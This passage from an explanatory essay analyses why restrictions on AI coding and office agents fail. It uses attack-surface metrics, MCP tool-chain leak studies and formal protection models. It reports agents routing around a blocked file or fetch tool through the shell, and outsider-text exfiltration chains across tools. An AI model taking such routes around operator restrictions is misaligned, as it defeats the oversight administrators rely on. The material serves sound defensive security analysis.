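Chen and colleagues needed only one working route to show that an outcome is within reach, but they had to rule out every easier route to show that it is out of reach or needs a reviewer. Because they may have missed one, they treat System Authority as a minimum and the number of participants an outcome needs as a maximum.

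This makes the evidence that restrictions fail stronger than the evidence that they work. OpenCode's Plan leaves at least 537 outcomes open, and finding more routes could not reduce that number. But a missed route could raise Gemini's count of 76 or lower Codex's count of 279 outcomes that need a reviewer. Principal Authority scores could move in either direction, because a new route may raise one participant's score and make another participant unnecessary.

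The three measures do not include frequency. The work is a September 2026 preprint and covers particular software versions. Before it appeared, the researchers privately told OpenAI and OpenCode about gaps they had found in the command checks, but they note that reporting the gaps does not mean the companies have confirmed them. The effect of the gaps differed between the products. In Codex, the agent still could not delete files outside the working folder without a reviewer, because the sandbox applied even to commands that had got past the check. OpenCode has no sandbox around its shell, so its agent could delete such files without a reviewer.

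### Agents compared with operating systems

*Ring-0 by Default*, an October 2026 preprint by Li, Huang and colleagues, covers a wider range of protections. It examines which mechanisms of an ordinary operating system have a counterpart inside a coding agent. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs. The paper argues that agents in effect work at that level by default, because whatever the model requests runs with the user's full rights, even if the request originated in a downloaded file.

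They took their checklist from standard operating systems textbooks so that it would include mechanisms nobody had looked for in agents. The list has 116 entries in 19 groups, covering areas such as files, memory, user identities and records of past actions. For each entry, they searched product documentation, source code and research papers for a counterpart.

Li and colleagues classed a mechanism as missing if they found no counterpart. They classed it as degraded if the function exists but its protection depends on the model following an instruction, or on a check that an agent can avoid by taking another route. The payroll rule is degraded in this sense. They consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because the system appears to have protection.

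By one count, 65 mechanisms are missing and 26 are degraded. Another 14 exist but behave so differently that the usual reasoning about operating systems doesn't apply to them. The remaining 11 work essentially the same way as their operating-system originals. Only four of those 11 are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the machine, not inside the agent.

The total of 65 is uncertain because the verdicts on 84 of the 116 mechanisms rest only on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms in experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and changed two verdicts from missing to degraded as a result. They calculate that if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing.

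That rate of 2 in 25 could be too low or too high for the rest of the list. Both changes concerned mechanisms first classed as missing, but the 25 also included mechanisms with other verdicts, so the error rate among the "missing" ones was higher. However, the researchers gave priority to entries that documentation could not settle, where mistakes were more likely, so the rate among the remaining entries may be lower.

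The checklist also counts some absences twice. The lack of crash reports appears under monitoring and again under start-up and shutdown. Control groups, which limit the resources a group of processes can use, appear under both isolation and resource limits. Other gaps don't give the agent a new way to reach anything. The lack of a debugger, for instance, makes it harder to find out why an agent changed a file, but doesn't help the agent change it.

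Li and colleagues also judged only what is inside the agent, so running it in a sandbox would not change their verdicts, even if the sandbox put the payroll file out of reach. The figure of 65 therefore supports the claim that most of the mechanisms on the checklist have no documented counterpart inside these agents, but it is not a count of the gaps in any company's system.

Their experiments provide some evidence about what agents do when a tool blocks an action. The researchers asked an agent to write a harmless file outside its working folder. In Gemini CLI, the file tool rejected the write even in the most permissive mode, but the shell could write to the same place. A real model, gpt-6.1-sol, wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had rejected the write. Nobody had attacked the agent or told it to get around a rule.

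This supports the view that a rule on one tool may not prevent the outcome it was meant to stop in ordinary work. But with only five runs, the reported 95 per cent interval extends down to 57 per cent, so the agent might use the shell much less often over many runs. The most permissive mode also removes protections that could have helped. In stricter modes, Codex has a sandbox and Claude Code asks for approval.

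How often an agent gets around a restriction may also depend on the program around the model. In another experiment, the same model ran in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code and was asked to fetch a page from an internal computer. The built-in fetch tools of Gemini CLI and Claude Code would not contact that computer, but the shell could reach it in all three products. The agent reached it in five of five runs in Codex and one of five in Gemini CLI, and it never tried in Claude Code. Li and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools that each product gives the model, including the fact that Codex has no built-in fetch tool, but they did not test these factors separately.

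The wording of a refusal might also affect what the agent does next. In one test, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code wrongly refused a harmless one, and its message told the agent it could try another tool. An administrator who wants the agent to leave the payroll file alone would do better with a refusal that names the file and tells the agent to ask the office manager.

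## How each added component adds attack surface

In the test by Li and colleagues, the agent could write outside its folder because the product gave it a shell as well as a file tool. Agents tend to be given more tools over time. Suppose that after the administrator writes his editor rule, the company gives the office agent a calendar connector, a web search tool and a document converter. The rule and the payroll file haven't changed, but each new program adds a route for data into or out of the system, and one of those routes may lead to the file.

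A system's attack surface is the set of entry points, channels and data through which someone can attack it. Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally for Windows. He listed features that attackers had often used, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts, then gave each a weight and added up the weights. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) reports that Howard and two colleagues scored seven versions of Windows this way, and that the scores agreed with what people already believed about each version's security. But the method needed an expert to choose the features and weights. Researchers who tried it on Linux found no systematic way to set the weights, so they counted every feature equally.

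### How the metric works

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, replaced the expert's list of features with properties that an analyst can find in the program itself. They begin with its methods, which are named pieces of code. A method is an entry point if it receives data from outside, whether from a user, another system or a stored file, and an exit point if it sends data out, for example by writing to a log. A method is also an entry point if it receives outside data through another method. For example, when a web server's login method passes a user's details to a second method that checks them, both methods are entry points.

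A program's attack surface consists of methods, channels and data. Channels are the connections through which someone reaches the program, such as a network socket. Data are stored items that the program shares with the outside world, such as configuration files. An attacker who can write to a file that the program later reads does not need to contact the program directly.

The office agent's calendar connector adds to each dimension of the attack surface. It has methods that read and send invitations, a connection to the calendar service, and a store of entries that the agent may read weeks after someone wrote them. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send an invitation, so the connector exposes the agent to text from strangers.

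A simple count would treat all these items alike. Manadhata and colleagues instead give each one a ratio:

contribution = damage potential / effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because someone who takes control of the method gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access rights needed to call it. In a study of file-transfer servers, a method has a damage potential of 5 if it runs as root, the all-powerful account on a Unix system, and 3 if it runs as an ordinary logged-in user. Effort is 5 if the caller must be root, 3 if the caller must log in and 1 if anyone can call the method. A root method therefore contributes 5/1 = 5 to the attack surface if anyone can call it, and 5/5 = 1 if only root can.

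Channels and data items get ratios in the same way. The analyst adds up the ratios within each dimension and reports three totals, not one:

attack surface = (sum over methods, sum over channels, sum over data items)

### Two file-transfer servers

Manadhata and colleagues applied this to ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, two open-source programs that let people move files to and from a computer. Wu-FTPD had 39 root entry and exit points that anyone could reach without logging in, and 11 that required a login. The rest ran as an ordinary user, 14 of them behind a login and 55 open to anonymous or guest users. Its total for methods is:

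11 × 5/3 + 39 × 5/1 + 14 × 3/3 + 55 × 3/1 = 392.33

The 39 open root methods contribute 195 to this total, almost half of it. Requiring a login for them would reduce that to 65 without removing any of the code that implements them.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

ProFTPD does better on methods, Wu-FTPD does slightly better on data, and they tie on channels. The published counts and weights for ProFTPD's methods actually add up to 322.00, but this doesn't change the ranking. Manadhata and colleagues let whoever is choosing between them decide which dimension matters more on their machine. Someone worried about an intruder gaining root would look at methods first.

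The ranking on methods also depends on the weights. Manadhata and colleagues varied the gaps between the values for successive levels of privilege and of access rights. With a gap of 2 for privilege and 17 for access rights, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. The order reversed with a gap of 17 for privilege and 6 for access rights, when ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. They recommend a medium gap for privilege so that both attributes influence the result. This is sensible, but the comparison then depends partly on a judgement about how much worse it is to lose one account than another.

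### What the metric leaves out

The totals don't measure code quality. A program with a large attack surface may have fewer faults than a program with a small one. Manadhata and Wing would ideally multiply each item's ratio by the probability that the item has an exploitable fault, but they consider these probabilities too hard to estimate. They set them all to 1, which treats every method as faulty. Whether larger or more complex programs have more faults is a separate empirical question.

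The metric also leaves out the attacker's skill and resources, and side channels, through which a program leaks information, for example by its timing. The researchers also did not find every entry point. They had no tool to trace indirect entry points automatically and counted none for the two file-transfer servers, so they describe their totals as underestimates.

Adding up the ratios can hide a single severe weakness. Manadhata and Wing imagine one system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another with a single entry point whose ratio is 999. The first has the larger total, though most people would consider it safer. They say the metric is only for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one program, where they don't expect such extremes. An office agent with a calendar connector and a command shell doesn't fit that description well, because the shell can do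 far more than the calendar.

The evidence for the metric is mostly indirect. In a survey of 20 experienced system administrators, 14 agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use an item. Manadhata and colleagues also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins and found that faults in methods with higher privileges tended to have higher severity ratings, while faults that required more access rights tended to have lower ones. But Microsoft already considers impact and difficulty when it rates severity, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a record of real attacks. As of 2007, the researchers had not validated the results for the two servers.

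The Sasser worm exploited a fault in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. It did not affect Windows Server 2003, where Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators.

### Adding a component without removing a route

Manadhata and Wing prove that adding one or more entry points, exit points, channels or shared data items to a system, without changing anything else, allows new potential attacks and rules out none of the old ones. Their proof is that an attacker can still do everything they could do before the addition, and can now also do something that uses a new item.

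In this model, a "potential attack" is any sequence of events in which the system takes in or sends out data, including ordinary use. The theorem therefore shows that adding to a system creates more ways to interact with it, but not how many of those ways are harmful.

The same reasoning applies to the graph of routes to the payroll file. Let c be the cost of the cheapest route still open, and let r be the cost of the cheapest route that a new component creates. If the old routes stay as they were, the new minimum is:

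min(c, r) ≤ c

Adding a component can lower the minimum effort required, but can't raise it. In the earlier invented example, changing a salary took 1 unit of effort through the editor, 2 through the shell and 5 through the backup service. Suppose the new document converter can overwrite the file with 4 units of effort.

| Tools the rule covers | Cheapest route before | Cheapest route after |
|---|---|---|
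| None | 1 | 1 |
| Editor | 2 | 2 |
| Editor and shell | 5 | 4 |
| Editor, shell and backup service | No route | 4 |

The converter does the most damage where an administrator had closed every other route, because it lets the agent change a file it couldn't change before. It makes no difference where the shell was left open, since the agent could already change the file that way. A company that has put real work into its controls therefore has more reason to examine each new tool than one whose controls were already easy to bypass.

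A new component can also make an existing route easier. A search tool that indexes the backups might lower the difficulty of the backup route from 5 to 3, even though it can't write to anything.

### Pairs of components

Some routes around an access control use two components together, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of components. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, so 10 components make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. When someone adds a tool to an agent that already has 20, they review one new tool but create 20 new pairs.

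Most pairs of components are harmless, and in conventional software many never interact. A calendar and a backup service can't affect each other unless a programmer connects them. In an agent, the model can pass any tool's output to another tool, so nobody has to build the connection in advance. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that linking two systems used to require engineers, who read the specifications and reviewed the security. Now an employee can connect several services and let the agent work out how to use them together.

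The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which programs called MCP servers provide. Installing one server may add many tools. Errico and colleagues say the official server from GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers more than 90, including some that delete files and others that only read proposed changes. They add that almost all applications that host agents automatically accept new tools when a server starts offering them. An agent can therefore gain tools even when nobody installs anything new.

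### The chance that at least one route is unchecked

Suppose an administrator is careful, and each route he deals with has only a 2 per cent chance of being left unchecked. If these chances are independent, the probability that every one of k routes is checked is 0.98 multiplied by itself k times, and the probability that at least one is open is:

P = 1 − 0.98^k

| Routes | Chance that at least one is unchecked | Average number unchecked |
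|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 |

The administrator's error rate is 2 per cent in every row. To keep the chance at 18 per cent as the system grows from 10 routes to 100, he would have to cut that rate to about 0.2 per cent.

In real systems, checks on different routes often don't fail independently. If all 100 routes relied on one piece of checking code with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one open route would be 2 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for independent checks. But if that code were wrong, all 100 routes would be open at once. The average number of unchecked routes is 2 in both cases.

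Some evidence suggests that weaknesses in MCP servers cluster. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), an analysis of 222 public repositories of Python MCP servers, reports that weaknesses in how a server handles the protocol often occur alongside weaknesses in its tools, data or prompts. If they do, the formula may overstate the chance that a company has at least one faulty route, and understate how many it has if it picks a bad server.

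The 2 per cent figure is invented. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a real figure for a related rate, from an analysis that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2 per cent of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. At that rate, ten servers chosen at random would have a 53 per cent chance of including at least one vulnerable server. But companies don't choose servers at random, and a vulnerability in a server may not open a route to anything the company wants to protect.

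### Tools that are harmless one at a time

A company could remove every vulnerable server and still be exposed to harmful combinations of actions. Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University describe one in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026). A user asks an agent to set up a new software project by copying a configuration file from an older project, and later asks it to publish the whole new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, a secret that gives access to a service, so publishing the project reveals the key.

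Copying a file between two of the user's own projects is harmless, and so is publishing a project that contains no secrets. The leak occurs only when the agent copies a file containing secrets into a project and then publishes that project. Adam and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, but don't report how often it happened. Nobody attacked the agent, and both tools worked as intended.

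A fixed rule for each tool could stop an agent from publishing a copied key only by banning copying or publishing altogether. Adam and colleagues expect users to disable such a ban quickly, because they need both functions. A better rule would depend on what the agent had already done, for example by blocking publication of any project into which it had copied a key. To write that rule, someone would have to anticipate that an agent might combine the two actions.

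Combinations matter more when an attacker is looking for them. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies leaks that need three abilities: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. If an agent has all three, an outsider's text can lead it to read private data and send it out. The researchers assume that each server is honest and secure on its own.

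The researchers collected 1,360 MCP servers offering 12,230 tools from two public directories and one open-source list, keeping only servers they could install and run directly. A language model read each tool's description and judged whether it had any of the three abilities, and three people checked its answers. This left 5,666 candidates. They then had an agent use each candidate, with invented secrets planted as test data where the tool allowed it, and examined the records to see whether the tool really had the ability.

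The tests confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062 tools (8.7 per cent), which came from 370 servers (27.2 per cent of the sample). Reading files or sending mail is often a tool's whole purpose, so these percentages measure how common the abilities are, not how many servers are faulty.

| Ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
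| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Examining the tools on this list one at a time would reveal only two that could complete a leak alone, but there are about 37.6 million ways to choose one tool for each of the three jobs (487 × 406 × 190). No company installs them all, and many combinations make no practical sense. But one tool of each type is enough for a possible chain, and an agent that can search the web, read files and send mail already has all three.

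Zhao and colleagues tested whether such chains work by building ten from popular tools, nine of them with tools from different servers, and trying each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked the test data at least once, though only 36 of the 100 attempts did. The chain that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a catalogue of music collections, and the researchers think the agent was less likely to use such unrelated tools together. They also let the agent run without asking for approval, which favours the attack, but they cite usage figures suggesting that more than 40 per cent of experienced users do the same.

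Results varied widely by model. In tests of seven models on one fixed chain, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to resist in nearly every set-up. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. All seven had the same three tools, so the route existed in the graph every time. A company that relies on a resistant model is relying on the model's tendency to refuse, much as it would with an instruction in the prompt, and may lose that protection when it changes models.

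The count of 1,062 is probably too low for this sample. About 30 per cent of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily obtain, and others needed elaborate installations or failed to run. The first stage also relied on tool descriptions, which can be incomplete. Adam and colleagues cite a tool whose description mentions only writing a file but whose code also sends usage statistics elsewhere, an exit point that an analyst reading the description would miss.

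*MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models with tools from several MCP servers and found that data ended up where the policy did not allow it at rates of 11.5 to 41.3 per cent, depending on the model. In a descriptive analysis, the type of mechanism through which the data moved accounted for about 62 per cent of the explained variation, and the choice of model for 32 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that the model mattered so much partly because they kept the chain fixed in that experiment. Instructions in the prompt reduced the rate in *MCPHunt* to 0.3 per cent in the best case, but their effect varied by model.

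### Components that take routes away

Some added components do reduce exposure. Errico and colleagues recommend enforcing policy in one place, with a gateway program that sits between an agent and several services and passes on only the requests its rules allow. They also recommend a private registry, which is an internal catalogue of MCP servers that the company has examined. They work for Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which have a commercial interest in such controls, but their reasoning does not depend on whose product a company buys.

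A gateway helps if it replaces the agent's direct connections. Suppose the payroll administrator has closed the editor and the shell and never installed the converter, so the agent's easiest remaining way to change salaries is through the backup service, with a difficulty of 5. He installs a gateway that blocks requests to restore the payroll file, and getting past it has a difficulty of 20. If he also cancels the agent's own login to the backup service, the difficulty of the easiest route rises from 5 to 20. If he leaves the login in place, perhaps because an old script needs it, the difficulty stays at 5 and the company has one more program to maintain.

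This is consistent with the theorem about additions, which covers only systems that gain resources and lose none. The improvement comes from cancelling the login, and the gateway makes that possible by letting the agent still use the backup service for other files. A private registry works the same way. Errico and colleagues want it paired with a block on installing servers from public sources. Without the block, the registry only gives employees one more place to get servers.

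The gateway also has its own attack surface, including an administration page, editable rules, and logins for all the services behind it. It has to inspect text from strangers, which makes the inspection code an entry point. If the agent can read a file containing the administration page's password, changing the gateway's rules might have a difficulty of only 3. The payroll file would then be easier to reach than it was before the administrator bought the gateway, even if he had cancelled the old login.

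Other security products have the same problem because they often need broad privileges. Guardian, the reviewing model in Codex, can cause some outcomes by itself. Errico and colleagues warn that monitoring systems are targets too, because someone who can alter the logs can hide what an agent has done. Logs can also expose the data they record. If the company logs the full output of every tool, each time the agent reads the payroll file it adds a copy of the salaries to the log, and anyone who can open the log can see them. Errico and colleagues advise storing only redacted versions of personal details and secrets.

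A gateway also concentrates risk. One that holds the logins for ten services replaces ten places to attack, each leading to one service, with a single place that leads to all of them. Like the single entry point with a ratio of 999, it poses a risk that adding up ratios measures poorly. The gateway may still be the better choice if the administrator uses the time he would have divided among ten programs to secure this one. He should also apply least privilege to the gateway, so that its login to the backup service can't restore the payroll file.

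## Why bypasses in complex systems are hard to rule out

Suppose the payroll administrator has blocked the agent from using the editor and the shell, and has replaced the agent's own login to the backup service with a well-protected gateway. He can truthfully tell the payroll department that the agent can't change a salary only if no route to the file remains, including routes that nobody has thought of.

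Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". A company can show that its payroll system prints payslips by printing one, but to show that nobody can misuse the system, it has to prove that it has anticipated every possible threat. They warn that people who concentrate on a few mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may become falsely confident about the whole system. Even if the gateway is flawless, the agent could reach the payroll file through a program the gateway doesn't cover.

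### What testing can show

Testing covers only the routes that testers try, and an agent with 20 tools can make five calls in 20^5 = 3.2 million different sequences, not counting the different arguments it could give each tool.

Suppose the administrator gives the agent 300 ordinary tasks and the payroll file never changes. If the agent changed the file in 1 per cent of such tasks, the chance of seeing no changes would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. He can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But at a rate just below that, an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a month could still change the file several times in that month. The result also applies only to tasks like those he tested, so it gives him little information about whether an attacker could find an unusual request that works.

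If a single test changes the file, the administrator knows that a route exists. In the 1970s, Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all gained unauthorized access. Even systems designed with security as an important aim had flaws that let people bypass their controls, and nobody had a complete method for keeping such flaws out of large systems.

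Instead of testing, an auditor can reason about the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder show why this is hard with the question, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" The auditor must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

### Rights in a matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this kind of question into mathematics. They describe a system by a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. A simple matrix for the office might look like this:

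| | Payroll file | Leave calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | own, read, write | read |
| Office agent | none | read |

Subjects can also appear as columns, because one program may have rights over another.

Commands change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. There are only six kinds of operation: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. For example, this command lets the owner of a file give someone else permission to write to it:

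```
command CONFER_write(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter write into (friend, file)
end
```

A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that didn't contain it before. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can make that right leak. In this model, a right has leaked even if the same command immediately deletes it, since a program may have used it in the meantime. For example, an agent that can write to the payroll file for one second can change a salary.

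The office matrix is unsafe by this definition because the clerk can give the agent write access whenever she likes. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing the subjects the owner trusts not to give the right away, then asking whether the remaining subjects can leak it.

### Why no program can answer for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that whether a right can leak is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every protection system and starting matrix.

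Their proof uses Turing machines, simple idealized computers with an endless tape divided into cells that each contain one symbol. At each step the machine reads one cell, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which internal state it enters. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can always predict whether such a machine will eventually stop. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a machine that does the opposite of whatever the program predicts for that machine.

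Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that imitates any Turing machine:

| Turing machine | Protection system |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
| The order of the cells | Each subject owns the next one |
| The symbol in a cell | A right that the subject has over itself |
| The machine's state and position | A further right that one subject has over itself |
| A step of the machine | A command |
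| Moving onto unused tape | A command that creates a subject |

Suppose the machine is in state q, reads the symbol X, replaces it with Y, and moves left into state p. The matching command checks that a subject has the rights q and X over itself and that the subject's left-hand neighbour owns it. The command then deletes q and X from the subject's rights over itself, adds Y, and gives the neighbour the right p over itself.

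At most one command can run at any moment, so the protection system has to follow the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always determine whether this right leaks could also determine whether the machine stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Writing a separate program for each protection system doesn't help. Harrison and colleagues used a Turing machine that can imitate every other Turing machine to construct a single protection system whose safety no program can determine for every starting matrix.

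### How much the theorem matters in an office

The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but a proof for a particular company's system may still be possible. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to programming-language grammars, some of which are ambiguous, meaning they allow two readings of the same line. No program can detect ambiguity in every grammar, yet people have proved that particular grammars are unambiguous. Many useful grammars also pass a test that guarantees they are unambiguous, though a grammar that fails it might be unambiguous too. Miller's topology bound is a similar test for access control, since it can rule out a route but can't confirm one.

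The theorem also does not explain why the original payroll rule failed. Anyone who asked which tools could write to the file would have found the shell in a few minutes. Undecidability is a poor excuse for a supplier who leaves such a route open.

Real computers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable. With 10 subjects, 50 objects and three kinds of right, the matrix has 1,500 entries, each present or absent. A program could in principle examine every possible matrix, but there are 2^1,500 of them, a number with 452 digits. Harrison and colleagues proved that even without commands that create anything, the general problem is among the hardest solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. They add that the time required therefore probably grows exponentially. Many individual systems will be much easier to check.

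### Restrictions that make the question answerable

Researchers have looked for restrictions that make safety decidable while leaving a system useful. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) reviews several of them.

| Restriction | Can a program always determine safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
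| Each command performs one operation | Yes |
| No deletion, and at most two checks per command | No |
| No deletion, and one check per command | Yes |
| New subjects get no more rights than their creator, and no two types can create each other | Yes |
| Only the four take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

These restrictions exclude some ordinary features. If each command can perform only one operation, no command can both create a file and make its creator the owner. Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". With only one check per command, an administrator can't require both that the agent has access to a folder and that a manager has approved the change.

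The restriction on creating subjects is closer to how some agents work. An agent that starts a helper could be limited to giving it rights the agent already has. But the restriction would not allow planning agents to start coding agents if coding agents could also start planning agents.

Harrison and colleagues also noticed that when each command performs one operation, every leak has a short proof, which is the list of commands that lead to it, though that list may be hard to find. They think it probable that no method can guarantee a short proof of safety for every safe system. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported two errors in the 1976 paper. One, which they correct, is in the proof of how hard this restricted problem is. Neither is in the proof that the general problem is undecidable.

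### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, observed that simple protection operations "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". The take-grant model shows this clearly. It represents a system as a graph in which labelled arrows show rights, and allows four rules:

- **Take:** a subject that has the take right over something can acquire any right that it holds.
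- **Grant:** a subject that has the grant right over something can give it any right that the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose the payroll clerk's program has the take right over the office agent and can write to the payroll file. The agent has no rights over the clerk's program. Rights seem able to flow only from the agent to the clerk, but if both cooperate, they can also flow the other way:

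1. The agent creates an empty folder and has the take and grant rights over it.
2. The clerk's program takes the grant right over the folder from the agent.
3. The clerk's program grants the folder the right to write to the payroll file.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

Bishop explains that the direction and label of a take or grant arrow do not matter between cooperating subjects. A program can therefore determine whether a right can spread by looking for suitable chains of these arrows, without trying sequences of commands, even if subjects can create any number of new things. A related test determines whether a subject can obtain the right when none of its original holders grants it to anyone.

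In exchange, the designer has to accept these four rules. Harrison and colleagues let a designer write any command that follows their format, but in take-grant the checks and operations are fixed, so an administrator can't add a rule that gives the agent write access only after two managers have approved it. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that, with suitable extensions, the model can help find security flaws in existing systems.

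Bishop also points out that information can move even when no rights are transferred. If the agent may read the payroll file and write to a report that an intern may read, the intern can learn the salaries without gaining the right to read the payroll file. A complete analysis of who can obtain read access to that file would miss this, so Bishop adds separate rules for how information moves.

He also distinguishes a safe model, whose rules can't lead to a forbidden transfer, from a secure system, which requires both a safe model and programs that implement it correctly. If a programming error lets the backup service restore the payroll file when the model doesn't allow it, the salaries can still change even though the proof of safety is valid.

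### When secure components are joined

A company might check each component separately to avoid analysing the whole system. This doesn't always work for information-flow properties, which limit what someone can learn about private inputs by watching public outputs. For example, generalized noninterference roughly requires that every public output a component can produce could have occurred with any private input, so an observer can't rule out any private input.

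Suppose a payroll service knows a secret bit s, which is 1 if the company plans pay cuts and 0 if it doesn't. The payroll service also chooses a random bit a and sends it privately to the backup service. The backup service chooses a random bit b and sends it privately to the payroll service. Each service then publishes a status message:

- The payroll service publishes whether s + a + b is odd or even.
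- The backup service publishes whether a + b is odd or even.

Each service has the property by itself. Whatever a the backup service receives, its own random b can make the sum odd or even. Whatever s and b the payroll service receives, its own random a can do the same. But an employee who sees both messages can work out the secret:

| a | b | Backup service publishes | Payroll service if s = 0 | Payroll service if s = 1 |
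|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | even | even | odd |
| 0 | 1 | odd | odd | even |
| 1 | 0 | odd | odd | even |
| 1 | 1 | even | even | odd |

s is 0 if the two messages match and 1 if they differ. The random bits hide the secret from anyone who sees only one message, but they cancel out when someone compares both.

The leak depends on feedback, where each service's output affects the other. If the backup service did not share b, the payroll service would publish only whether s + a is odd or even. Comparing the messages would then reveal only whether s + b is odd or even, and the random b would still hide s. Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) prove in *How and why feedback composition fails* that only feedback connections can break generalized noninterference in this way.

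McCullough (1987), in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, proposed a security property that would still hold when components are joined. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several such properties. One, noninference, requires that for every possible run of a system, the same run with all private inputs and outputs removed is also possible. Noninference and the stricter property of separability both still hold when components are connected with feedback. Generalized noninterference still holds when one component feeds another in a single direction, but with feedback, whether it holds depends on the particular system.

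McLean also shows why testing individual runs is especially weak here. If a system's private inputs and public outputs can occur in any combination, an observer learns nothing about the inputs from the outputs. A second system allows only the runs in which the public output repeats the private input one step later. It reveals every private input, even though each of its runs was also possible in the first system. A tester can't tell the two systems apart without knowing which other runs are possible.

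The problem also affects practical tools. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs can each satisfy the property enforced by several information-flow checkers, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

Some failures of this kind are easy to detect. In the cascade problem, a network connects computers that are each approved for certain differences in secrecy. One may be approved to hold top-secret and secret data, and another to hold secret and confidential data. An attacker who defeats both could move top-secret data down to confidential, even though neither computer was approved to protect against such a large drop. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to

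CD²U² + LDU

where C is the number of computers, D the number of data classes, U the number of user classes and L the number of links. With 20 computers, four classes of data, four of users and 50 links, this comes to about 6,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

An agent's loop contains feedback by design, because the result of each tool call can influence the next. Checking the mail connector and the file tool separately therefore gives little reason to assume that they are secure together. In most offices, nobody has even proved an information-flow property for either tool on its own.

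### Testing the claim that complexity is the enemy of security

These results show that complex arrangements can be hard to analyse. Whether complex programs have more security flaws is a separate question. Many security experts, including Bruce Schneier, say that complexity is the enemy of security, and his book *Beyond Fear* (2003) is a common reference for the claim. The usual reasoning is that complex code is harder to understand and test, so people make more mistakes and miss more of them.

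Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, tested this on the Firefox web browser and the Red Hat Enterprise Linux kernel, each with more than two million lines of code. They called a file vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release, and neutral if nobody had found one. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of files were vulnerable.

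The researchers calculated 28 metrics for each file. Some measured complexity, such as the number of lines or the connections to other code. Others measured churn (how often and how much the code had changed) or developer activity, such as how many people had worked on the file. In both projects, at least 24 of the 28 metrics differed between vulnerable and neutral files in the direction the researchers predicted.

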